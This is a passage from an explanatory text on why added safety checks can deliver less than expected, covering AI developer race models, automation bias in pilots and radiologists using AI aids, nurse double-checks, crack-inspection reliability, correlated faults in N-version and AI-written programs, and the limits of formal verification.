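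Companies that build products on someone else's AI model can face a similar problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that these companies bear the costs of accidents, while the provider is not liable and suffers no damage to its reputation. The provider then benefits financially from making its model safer only if it can charge its customers more as a result. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a developer brings a general-purpose technology to a certain level of safety, and a specialist company then decides how much safety to add. Weak regulation can reduce safety in this setting, although well-targeted rules can improve it and leave both companies better off.

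### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards might make the facilities less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

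In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a guard who secretly works for the attackers might let them past all the others, and any guard added could be such a traitor. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one is about 1% in a force of ten and almost 10% in a force of 100.

Social shirking is complacency within a group, such as when each guard at a site watches less carefully because others are watching too. Suppose one guard working alone stops 90% of intruders. Two guards who act independently match this only if each still stops at least about 68%, and if both relax further than that, the site would be safer with one guard.

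Overcompensation is risk compensation by an organisation. For example, a manager who has doubled the guard might agree to store more dangerous material on the site. Sagan made a related point about nuclear weapons in *More Will Be Worse*. He thought the United States might usefully share technology that only made new nuclear states' weapons safer and more secure, but warned that a broad policy of this kind could be highly counterproductive, depending on what it led those states to believe.

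Sagan's argument implies that extra guards could do harm, not that they usually do. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a generic security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses.

### Safer methods in a race between AI developers

Competition gives AI developers a further reason to use safety gains to increase speed or performance. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of this, which Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. The model starts from a curve that shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research raises the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But a company can also use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system and beat its rivals. If every company does this, the whole safety gain can disappear. Total risk can even rise, but only under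 restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

The outcome depends on how much room the companies have to improve performance. A reckless company may already be building the most powerful system it can, so a safety breakthrough just makes that system safer. A more careful company has been holding back performance, and may hold back less after a small breakthrough. Safety research could therefore help most where companies care least about safety. In a related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a developer who is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more so can often reduce it.

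In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the gain such a race would use up. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company bears only a third of the danger its speed adds but keeps all of the improvement in its chance of winning the market. In the baseline, each spends half of its computing power on making its models more capable, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan took that probability from a scenario and presents it as an illustration.

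If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. In the notation of the road-safety chapter, *f* is about −0.3. Competition causes only part of the speed-up, since the companies also speed up somewhat when a common rule sets one pace for all of them in their joint interest.

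In Gan's model, companies know exactly how well their safety research works. If they believed in the 25% improvement when it had not happened, they would still raise the share to 61%. By Gan's figures, the probability of catastrophe would then be between 75% and 79%, slightly higher than if nobody had claimed an improvement. As in the model of the overrated check, a real improvement loses part of its value, and believing in one that has not happened does harm.

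A safeguard could have a larger effect if it changed whether companies cooperate at all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that when the risk is low relative to the profit, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does, whereas when it is high, each company prefers to stop if the other stops. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a safety threshold, which advances at a speed *g* while the companies can advance at a speed of up to 1. Beyond the threshold, both companies face a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. If the disaster has a constant rate λ anywhere beyond the threshold, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace when

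λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β),

and racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium when λ > (1 − *g*)α. Between these values, either outcome is possible.

If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. With a disaster rate of 1.2, two companies that start level at the threshold can keep to it and face no risk. A new safeguard then cuts the rate to 0.4. Because racing is now two-thirds less dangerous, keeping to the threshold is no longer stable, and the companies race. If both race, they face a 33% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. Faster progress in safety has the opposite effect. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies can again keep to the threshold at a disaster rate of 0.4.

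All these results assume that companies respond to the size of the risk, but other work disputes this. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit every competitor alike, so even a very large risk cancels out of each one's decision about whether to move first and does not slow the race. A safer method would then give no competitor a new reason to speed up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result in human players, whose unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition and not on the level of risk. If AI companies behave like these players, *k* is close to zero and a better check would keep most of its benefit, but the race would be equally fast with or without it.

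## Studies of people who rely on checks

The theories in the last section leave open how strongly people respond to a check. In experiments on complacency and automation bias, psychologists have measured part of the response by giving people an aid that finds most faults and counting what they overlook when it fails. The evidence on risk compensation is more mixed and comes mostly from road users.

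### Supervising an automated aid

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an early experiment on complacency. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator run on a personal computer, 40 people steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated monitor watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The monitor missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the share of malfunctions it caught stayed either high or low throughout. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant monitor were noticing far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

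Participants detected failures very efficiently when watching the systems was their only task, however reliable the monitor was. They became complacent only when they had other work to do and the monitor's performance never varied. Most people who supervise automation at work are in that position, and their shifts last much longer than 20 minutes.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over the eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing the right button. Half of the students had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do. It was correct for 88 events, silent for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Skitka had told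 these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the six events that the aid did not report, while students with it missed an average of 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

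Overrating the aid doesn't explain this, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. In the model of the overrated check, people who underrate a check should be safer than people who know exactly how good it is. But these students didn't look for the failures they expected. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

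Even so, students with the aid did better overall. The table shows average scores by type of event. The report doesn't give the unaided students' score on the last type, but it can be calculated from their total.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid is silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
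| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. If they had stayed as alert as the unaided students, they would have kept all 11, so their reaction to the aid cancelled a little over half of the benefit. In the notation of the road-safety chapter, *f* is about −0.55. The attention they saved brought no other benefit, since they steered no better than the unaided students and found the task just as difficult.

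Whether such an aid improves safety depends on which events it gets wrong. This one was worth having if every error matters equally, but it did more harm than good if the events on which it fails are about twice as dangerous as the others. The second case is plausible because designers usually know most about the common and well-understood faults.

The aid alone was right on 88% of events, students without it on about 84%, and students with it on just under 89%. Combining the two added little accuracy because the students mostly repeated what the aid reported. Two independent checks this accurate should together have caught nearly everything.

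### Whether a second person helps

Skitka tested whether having a second person watch would help. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the screen and also worked through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

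The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. If each member of a pair had independently missed unannounced events at the average crew's rate of 31%, the pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. A study of this size would probably have detected a difference that large. Of the other measures Skitka tried, only explicit training about these errors helped, and it reduced only how often crews followed wrong instructions. A companion study at NASA found that pairs of professional pilots also made both kinds of error, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

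The co-pilots were busy, and both members of a pair had the same aid to rely on. People in groups also tend to try less hard, which Sagan called social shirking among guards. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) directly observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. IVTEAM's summary, *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*, reports that the nurses nearly always carried out the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse had already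 given the other the information to be confirmed. Errors were no less frequent or severe with primed double-checks than with a check by a single nurse.

The nurses' double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Priming makes them almost useless, because if the first nurse misreads a dose and says it aloud, the second hears the wrong number before looking at the label.

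Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports a more encouraging result from the same study. When nurses double-checked a medicine that did not require it, errors were less likely and less serious. Perhaps nurses who ask for an optional check are worried about something in particular, so both nurses look properly. Or careful nurses, who would have made fewer errors anyway, may be more likely to ask. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

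An older comparison found a small benefit from double-checking. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, double-checking was associated with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given and single-checking with 2.98. If the first nurses were equally careful in both groups, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors the first missed. A second nurse who caught 80% would have brought the rate to about 0.6. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

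A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* explains that most of the reviewed studies had not defined independent double-checking or examined whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites the same review for a stronger claim, that double-checking as nurses carry it out is not effective. The weaker claim is safer, because researchers who don't record whether the second nurse worked independently can't tell whether independent double-checking fails or is rarely done.

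Simulations show in more detail what happens during these checks. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had occurred before the nurses' double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses discussed the wrong step but did not recognise it as wrong, and in the other 15 they did not discuss it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in giving opioids safely, the median participant performed one of the seven parts of a double-check. Nearly half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other six.

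A second signature on a chart is weak evidence that anyone looked carefully. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found several reasons why nurses cut the procedure short, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that there was little risk or need. Most doses are correct, so nurses find nothing in nearly every double-check and have little reason to expect an error in the next one.

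### Faults that people rarely see

People are also more likely to overlook something when it is rare, even with no aid or colleague to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

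In later experiments, people who missed a target often knew it was there but had answered too quickly, and they caught the mistake if they had a chance to correct it. An inspector who can go back to a weld may therefore do better than a laboratory participant who can't change an answer.

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer can also look again, and they have strong reasons to be careful. Normally, about three in 1,000 of the mammograms they read show a cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers stayed rare, at about 1% of all cases. Each case went to one radiologist. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was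 an experiment.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but 12% of the same cancers in the session where half of the cases had cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven, and at least one found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to a trained reader.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the experimental session differed in more than how common the cancers were. A fairer comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would have known at once that something was wrong if half of the cases in the clinic had suddenly shown cancer. Evans and colleagues also argue that the most obvious alternative explanation, a difference in motivation, would have produced the opposite result. Radiologists should have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed that a patient's life depended on the answer, but they missed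 more cancers there.

There are two explanations for this effect of rarity. One is that people require stronger evidence before they report something rare. Someone who has looked at hundreds of normal images will treat an ambiguous shadow as normal and stop searching sooner. This reduces false alarms as well as detections, and the radiologists did raise somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), although the difference could have been chance. On this account the radiologists weren't careless, because requiring stronger evidence of something rare is usually sensible. But it can do harm when missing a cancer is much worse than ordering another test.

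The other explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Both explanations could be true of the same searcher, but only mind wandering resembles complacency, and asking people to concentrate would address only mind wandering.

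A particular kind of fault can be rare even if faults in general are not. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The players found forbidden items regularly, so they could not have judged from their overall success how well they detected the rarest kinds.

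Adding a second searcher doesn't seem to solve this either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the effect. Having two people search together didn't work, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly. Only mixing in short periods of frequent targets with feedback worked, but it also increased false alarms.

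These results show that a human inspector's detection probability *d* falls as the share of faulty systems *p* falls, whereas the Bayes formula treats the two as separate numbers. Suppose that an inspector catches 88% of faults in a trial where half of the specimens are faulty, then moves to a factory where 1% are. If *d* stayed at 88%, about 0.12% of the products that passed would be faulty. If it fell to 70%, as it did for the radiologists, 0.30% would be, two and a half times as many. The products would still be far safer than if half were faulty to begin with, so making fewer faulty ones still helps. But a detection probability from a trial with many faults will be too high for a workplace with few.

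Evans and colleagues name the search for fatigue cracks in bridges as another task of this kind. Campbell and colleagues tested inspectors on a mock-up that contained dozens of cracks. An inspector on a real bridge may find far fewer in a day, and may then miss a larger share of those present.

### People who check the output of AI

Radiologists now also read images with AI systems that suggest a diagnosis, so they face both problems at once. In the best-known experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

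| Experience of the radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still rated more than half of the images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The fall in accuracy from about 80% combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, because the readers in both columns had a suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, since the readers were responding to a simulated product.

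*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* separates the two effects better, because its participants interpreted each X-ray before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points for students. At these rates, the feedback improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time, or more than about 42% of the time for students. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead than people who see the AI's answer first, so showing the feedback second could be the better way to use the system.

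*From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians images that explained the AI's decisions did not significantly reduce this effect. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they had been warned that the system was unreliable, much as the students in Skitka's study relied on an aid they knew could fail. In pathology, an AI assistant improved results overall but led readers to wrong answers on difficult cases, where a second opinion would have been most valuable.

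The same seems to apply to large language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used such a model for diagnosis, even when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that the models' fluent, confident language could make the bias worse, but none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly. A 2026 meta-analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that working with a language model may help, depending on the task, but that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

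The older pattern therefore holds for AI, at least among clinicians. People do better with the aid when it is right and worse when it is wrong, and experts are less affected but not immune, as the 2010 review of complacency had concluded. It is less clear how far this applies to programmers who review code written by AI. They can run the code, which gives them evidence that a radiologist looking at one image doesn't have. But the students in Skitka's study also had accurate gauges to check, and often didn't use them.

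### How far laboratory results carry over

Laboratory studies are good at isolating a cause. Skitka could compare how people handled the same events with and without the aid, which no airline could do with real emergencies. But her participants were students earning course credit, they practised for minutes, and missing an event put nobody in danger. One might expect professionals with real responsibilities to do much better.

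Higher stakes may make people more careful in general, but they don't seem to remove these effects. In the study of mammograms, radiologists missed more cancers when they thought the patients were real. In hospitals, nurses who knew that a child's safety was at stake still did double-checks that could hardly have found an error.

Aids also fail much more often in experiments than most aids do in service, because a researcher needs enough failures to count. Skitka's aid was wrong 12% of the time, and Dratsch's was wrong 30% of the time after the introductory cases. If an aid in service fails to announce one event in 1,000, the people supervising it will have had less practice at catching failures and less reason to expect one. Even if they caught none, only one event in 1,000 would go unnoticed, compared with about 24 in 1,000 for Skitka's students. A better aid can therefore improve safety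 while making its supervisors worse at catching its failures. It is dangerous, however, to count the supervisor as a separate layer of protection, and for a very reliable aid it may be more realistic to assume that the supervisor adds nothing.

Field studies show what happens under real conditions, but usually leave several explanations open. For example, hospitals require double-checks for medicines that are already more dangerous, and nurses decide when to do extra ones. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this problem by putting cases with known answers into ordinary work. Disguising 100 cases took them nine months and much effort. They suggest that hospitals could insert such cases routinely, which would measure detection probabilities under normal working conditions.

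### Whether protected people take more risk

All of these studies count what people overlook. To test whether people also take more risks, researchers have mostly studied protective equipment. Hasanzadeh, de la Garza and Geller (2020), in *Latent Effect of Safety Interventions*, had people do a roofing task in a mixed-reality simulation with different amounts of fall protection. With more protection, they took more risks near the edge of the roof. The experiment isolates the cause well because the task and roof stayed the same. But nobody could fall from a virtual roof, so it is better evidence that people respond to protection than of how much danger a working roofer would accept.

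On real roads, drivers respond much more to some protections than to others. The randomised study of Munich taxis is the most convincing evidence of a large response. It found no net change in crashes, which corresponds to an *f* of about −1 if anti-lock brakes should have reduced them. This figure somewhat exaggerates the loss because it ignores how severe the crashes were. On the newly lit Norwegian road, drivers' reactions probably cancelled only part of the benefit.

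Seat belts appear to cause little or no extra careless driving, contrary to Peltzman's original conclusion. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, later used data on actual belt use across the United States and found no significant evidence of such an effect. They also found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, although by considerably less than the government's road-safety agency had assumed.

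Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are a particularly useful test because a driver's seat belt doesn't protect them. A rise anywhere near the 41% in the earlier example should be clear in national statistics, but a small rise could be hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes, such as those in traffic volume, speed limits and police enforcement.

Drivers may respond differently to better brakes and seat belts because brakes also help them in ordinary driving. Better brakes let a taxi driver brake later and reach the next customer sooner, and the driver feels the improvement at every stop. A seat belt makes no difference to the journey unless there is a crash. This explanation fits the road data, but the studies were not designed to test it.

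Unlike brakes and seat belts, a passed check goes unnoticed by most of the people it concerns. It doesn't make a bridge feel stronger to the people crossing it, and most of them don't know when it was last inspected. Only those who see the report can respond to it, such as an owner deciding on a weight limit or a company deciding how widely to release an AI model. They make a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, and colleagues, lawyers and rules often restrain them. Drivers' reactions to brakes and belts are therefore a poor guide to the size of *k* for these people. A direct estimate would require comparing the decisions of owners or developers who had received a clean report with those of similar ones who had not.

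## Measurements of what checks miss

Researchers can measure what a check tends to miss by running it on known faults, as in the bridge experiment, or by examining the same system with a second method and counting the faults the first one overlooked. They have done this for crack inspection, redundant software and software verified by mathematical proof.

### Crack inspection

Aircraft inspectors search for cracks using nondestructive inspection (NDI), methods such as ultrasound and eddy currents that don't damage the part. In *NDI looks to increase reliability*, West quotes US Air Force engineer Karl Kraft, who cares less about the smallest flaw an inspector can find than about the largest one the inspector may miss. The Air Force assumes that a crack of that size is present and schedules the next inspection before the crack could become dangerous.

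To estimate that size, engineers draw a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the share of cracks of each length that inspectors find. They hand inspectors specimens with cracks of known length and record the hits and misses. Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, fitted a log-odds model to results of this kind. In its usual form, with *a* for the length of the crack, the model is

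ln[POD(*a*) / (1 − POD(*a*))] = α + β ln *a*.

POD(*a*) is the detection probability *d* for cracks of length *a*. A computer finds the values of α and β that make the recorded hits and misses most likely, and a larger β means a steeper curve. In one of Berens and Hovey's data sets, β was 1.7. Under the model, inspectors who find half of the cracks of a certain length then find 76% of those twice as long and 90% of those 3.6 times as long. In another data set, β was only 0.88, and cracks had to be 12 times as long for inspectors to find 90%.

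Some instruments also record how strong a signal each crack produces. Engineers can then estimate how the signal grows with crack length and how widely it scatters, and calculate how often it would exceed the threshold for reporting a crack. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, part of a handbook for aircraft designers, describes both methods. It adds that engineers in the 1970s tried sorting cracks into narrow ranges of length and counting how many were detected in each, but stopped because this required too many specimens.

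Berens and Hovey's data came from "Have Cracks, Will Travel", a 1970s US Air Force study that measured how well inspectors at Air Force facilities found cracks. According to AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, the study demonstrated that inspections needed to become more reliable. Inspectors often disagreed about cracks of the same length. Berens and Hovey attribute such differences to the inspector's ability and attitude, the structure, the working environment, and the crack's position and orientation.

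Training seemed to matter in later Air Force trials of eddy-current inspection, where inspectors from the Air Force's own school typically did better, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nondestructive inspection team strives to increase reliability*. A single detection curve for a whole workforce hides such differences. If half of the inspectors find 99% of cracks of some length and the other half find 81%, the average is 90%, but a crack of that length is 19 times as likely to be missed if one of the weaker inspectors checks the aircraft. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* therefore recommends choosing inspectors for a trial at random, in proportion to how many inspections each one does.

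### What "90% with 95% confidence" means

Engineers usually summarise the curve with one number, the crack size for which they have 95% confidence that inspectors detect at least 90% of cracks. The simplest way to demonstrate this for a given size is for inspectors to examine 29 cracks of that size and find them all. If their true detection probability were only 90%, they would have a 4.7% chance of doing so. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, just too high for 95% confidence.

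The 95% means that if engineers repeated the trial many times with new specimens and calculated the crack size each time, about 95% of their answers would be at least as large as the true 90% size. The answer from one trial can therefore be quite far from the true size. Even inspectors who find 95% of such cracks have a 77% chance of failing the demonstration by missing at least one of the 29.

AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* explains that the Air Force's guidelines use a 90% detection rate because a higher figure would have required much larger trials. Demonstrating 99% in the same way would require inspecting 299 cracks without a miss. Repeatedly inspecting the same few cracks is no substitute, because it doesn't show how cracks differ from each other. The 30 bridge inspectors' 2,100 answers about the painted part of the bridge covered only 70 cracks.

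According to AFGROW, a manual eddy-current inspection under good conditions can detect cracks as small as 0.03 to 0.04 inches, and an automated one can detect cracks as small as 0.005 to 0.01 inches, but most routine inspections are not designed to reach these limits. The number of cracks that remain after an inspection can't be calculated from these figures alone because, as in the Bayes formula, it also depends on how many cracks of each size were there beforehand.

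### Redundant software

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task. The finished system runs every version and follows the majority, so each version checks the others. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

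The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. The programmers hadn't been overconfident. Of the 21 who estimated their own program's reliability, half put it at 95% or less. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

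About half the faults involved two or more programs, and some programmers who had never met made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Some engineers had proposed testing critical software by running two versions and accepting every answer on which they agreed. That check would miss a fault whenever both versions gave the same wrong answer.

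Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the objectors' own experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had tested the failures in the critics' experiment for independence. Counting identical faults can't show whether failures are independent, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The specification in the critics' experiment had also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the versions little room to differ. Shimeall and Leveson had found in a study of eight programs that even extensive testing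 was unlikely to catch the faults behind shared failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. The programmers had used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the analysis, yet the failures were again not independent. Another critic, Michael Lyu, still called the correlation of faults "debatable" years later, in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The evidence on independence favours Knight and Leveson. They claimed only that engineers who assume independence will overrate N-version programming, not that it is useless.

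### Redundant software written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, using AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

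Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting among three versions reduced failures in both experiments, but by very different amounts. The table gives average failure rates per input. The figures for the older experiments come from Knight and Leveson's reply.

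| Experiment | Versions | One version | Three versions voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18-fold |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30-fold |
| Kelly, three specifications | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4-fold |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 3-fold |

Kelly's programs may have been tested on deliberately difficult inputs, so his figures are hard to compare with the rest. An 18-fold reduction is useful, but if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about one input in a million, given the programs' individual failure rates. The actual rate was nearly 40 times as high. With the AI agents, voting mainly protected against the occasional very bad program. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419.

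In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models, many of them small or older, wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent, compared with only 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, and failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, where an independent check would have been most useful. Even the best pair of models did slightly worse than the best single model.

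### Faults in formally verified software

Shared faults are less of a problem in C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. But they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, and they suggested this was because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. Knight and Leveson's programs shared faults even though separate teams wrote them, so the compilers' diversity seems to have come from their different methods.

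The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the main stages of translation preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still exposed some faults. Several were in the front end, which first reads the C code and which the proof did not then cover. Others arose because the developers' description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. But in the proved middle stages, Yang and colleagues found none of the errors that they had found in those stages of every other compiler. After the developers made corrections, about six years of computer time spent on testing revealed no more cases of CompCert producing wrong code.

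In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three systems that had machine-checked proofs and were designed to run across several computers. They found 16 faults, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers to users.

| Where the faults lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and other software | 11 |
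| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

The proofs had therefore removed the kind of fault they were meant to remove, but 16 other faults remained, so it would have been a mistake to take "verified" as describing the whole system. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, which could automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults. Fairly ordinary tests can add a lot to a proof because they find different faults.

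### Proofs of the wrong statement

No proof checker can find faults like the three in specifications. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list and specifies only that the numbers in the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof checker checks only whether the proof shows that the program meets the specification, so a person has to check whether the specification describes what people want.

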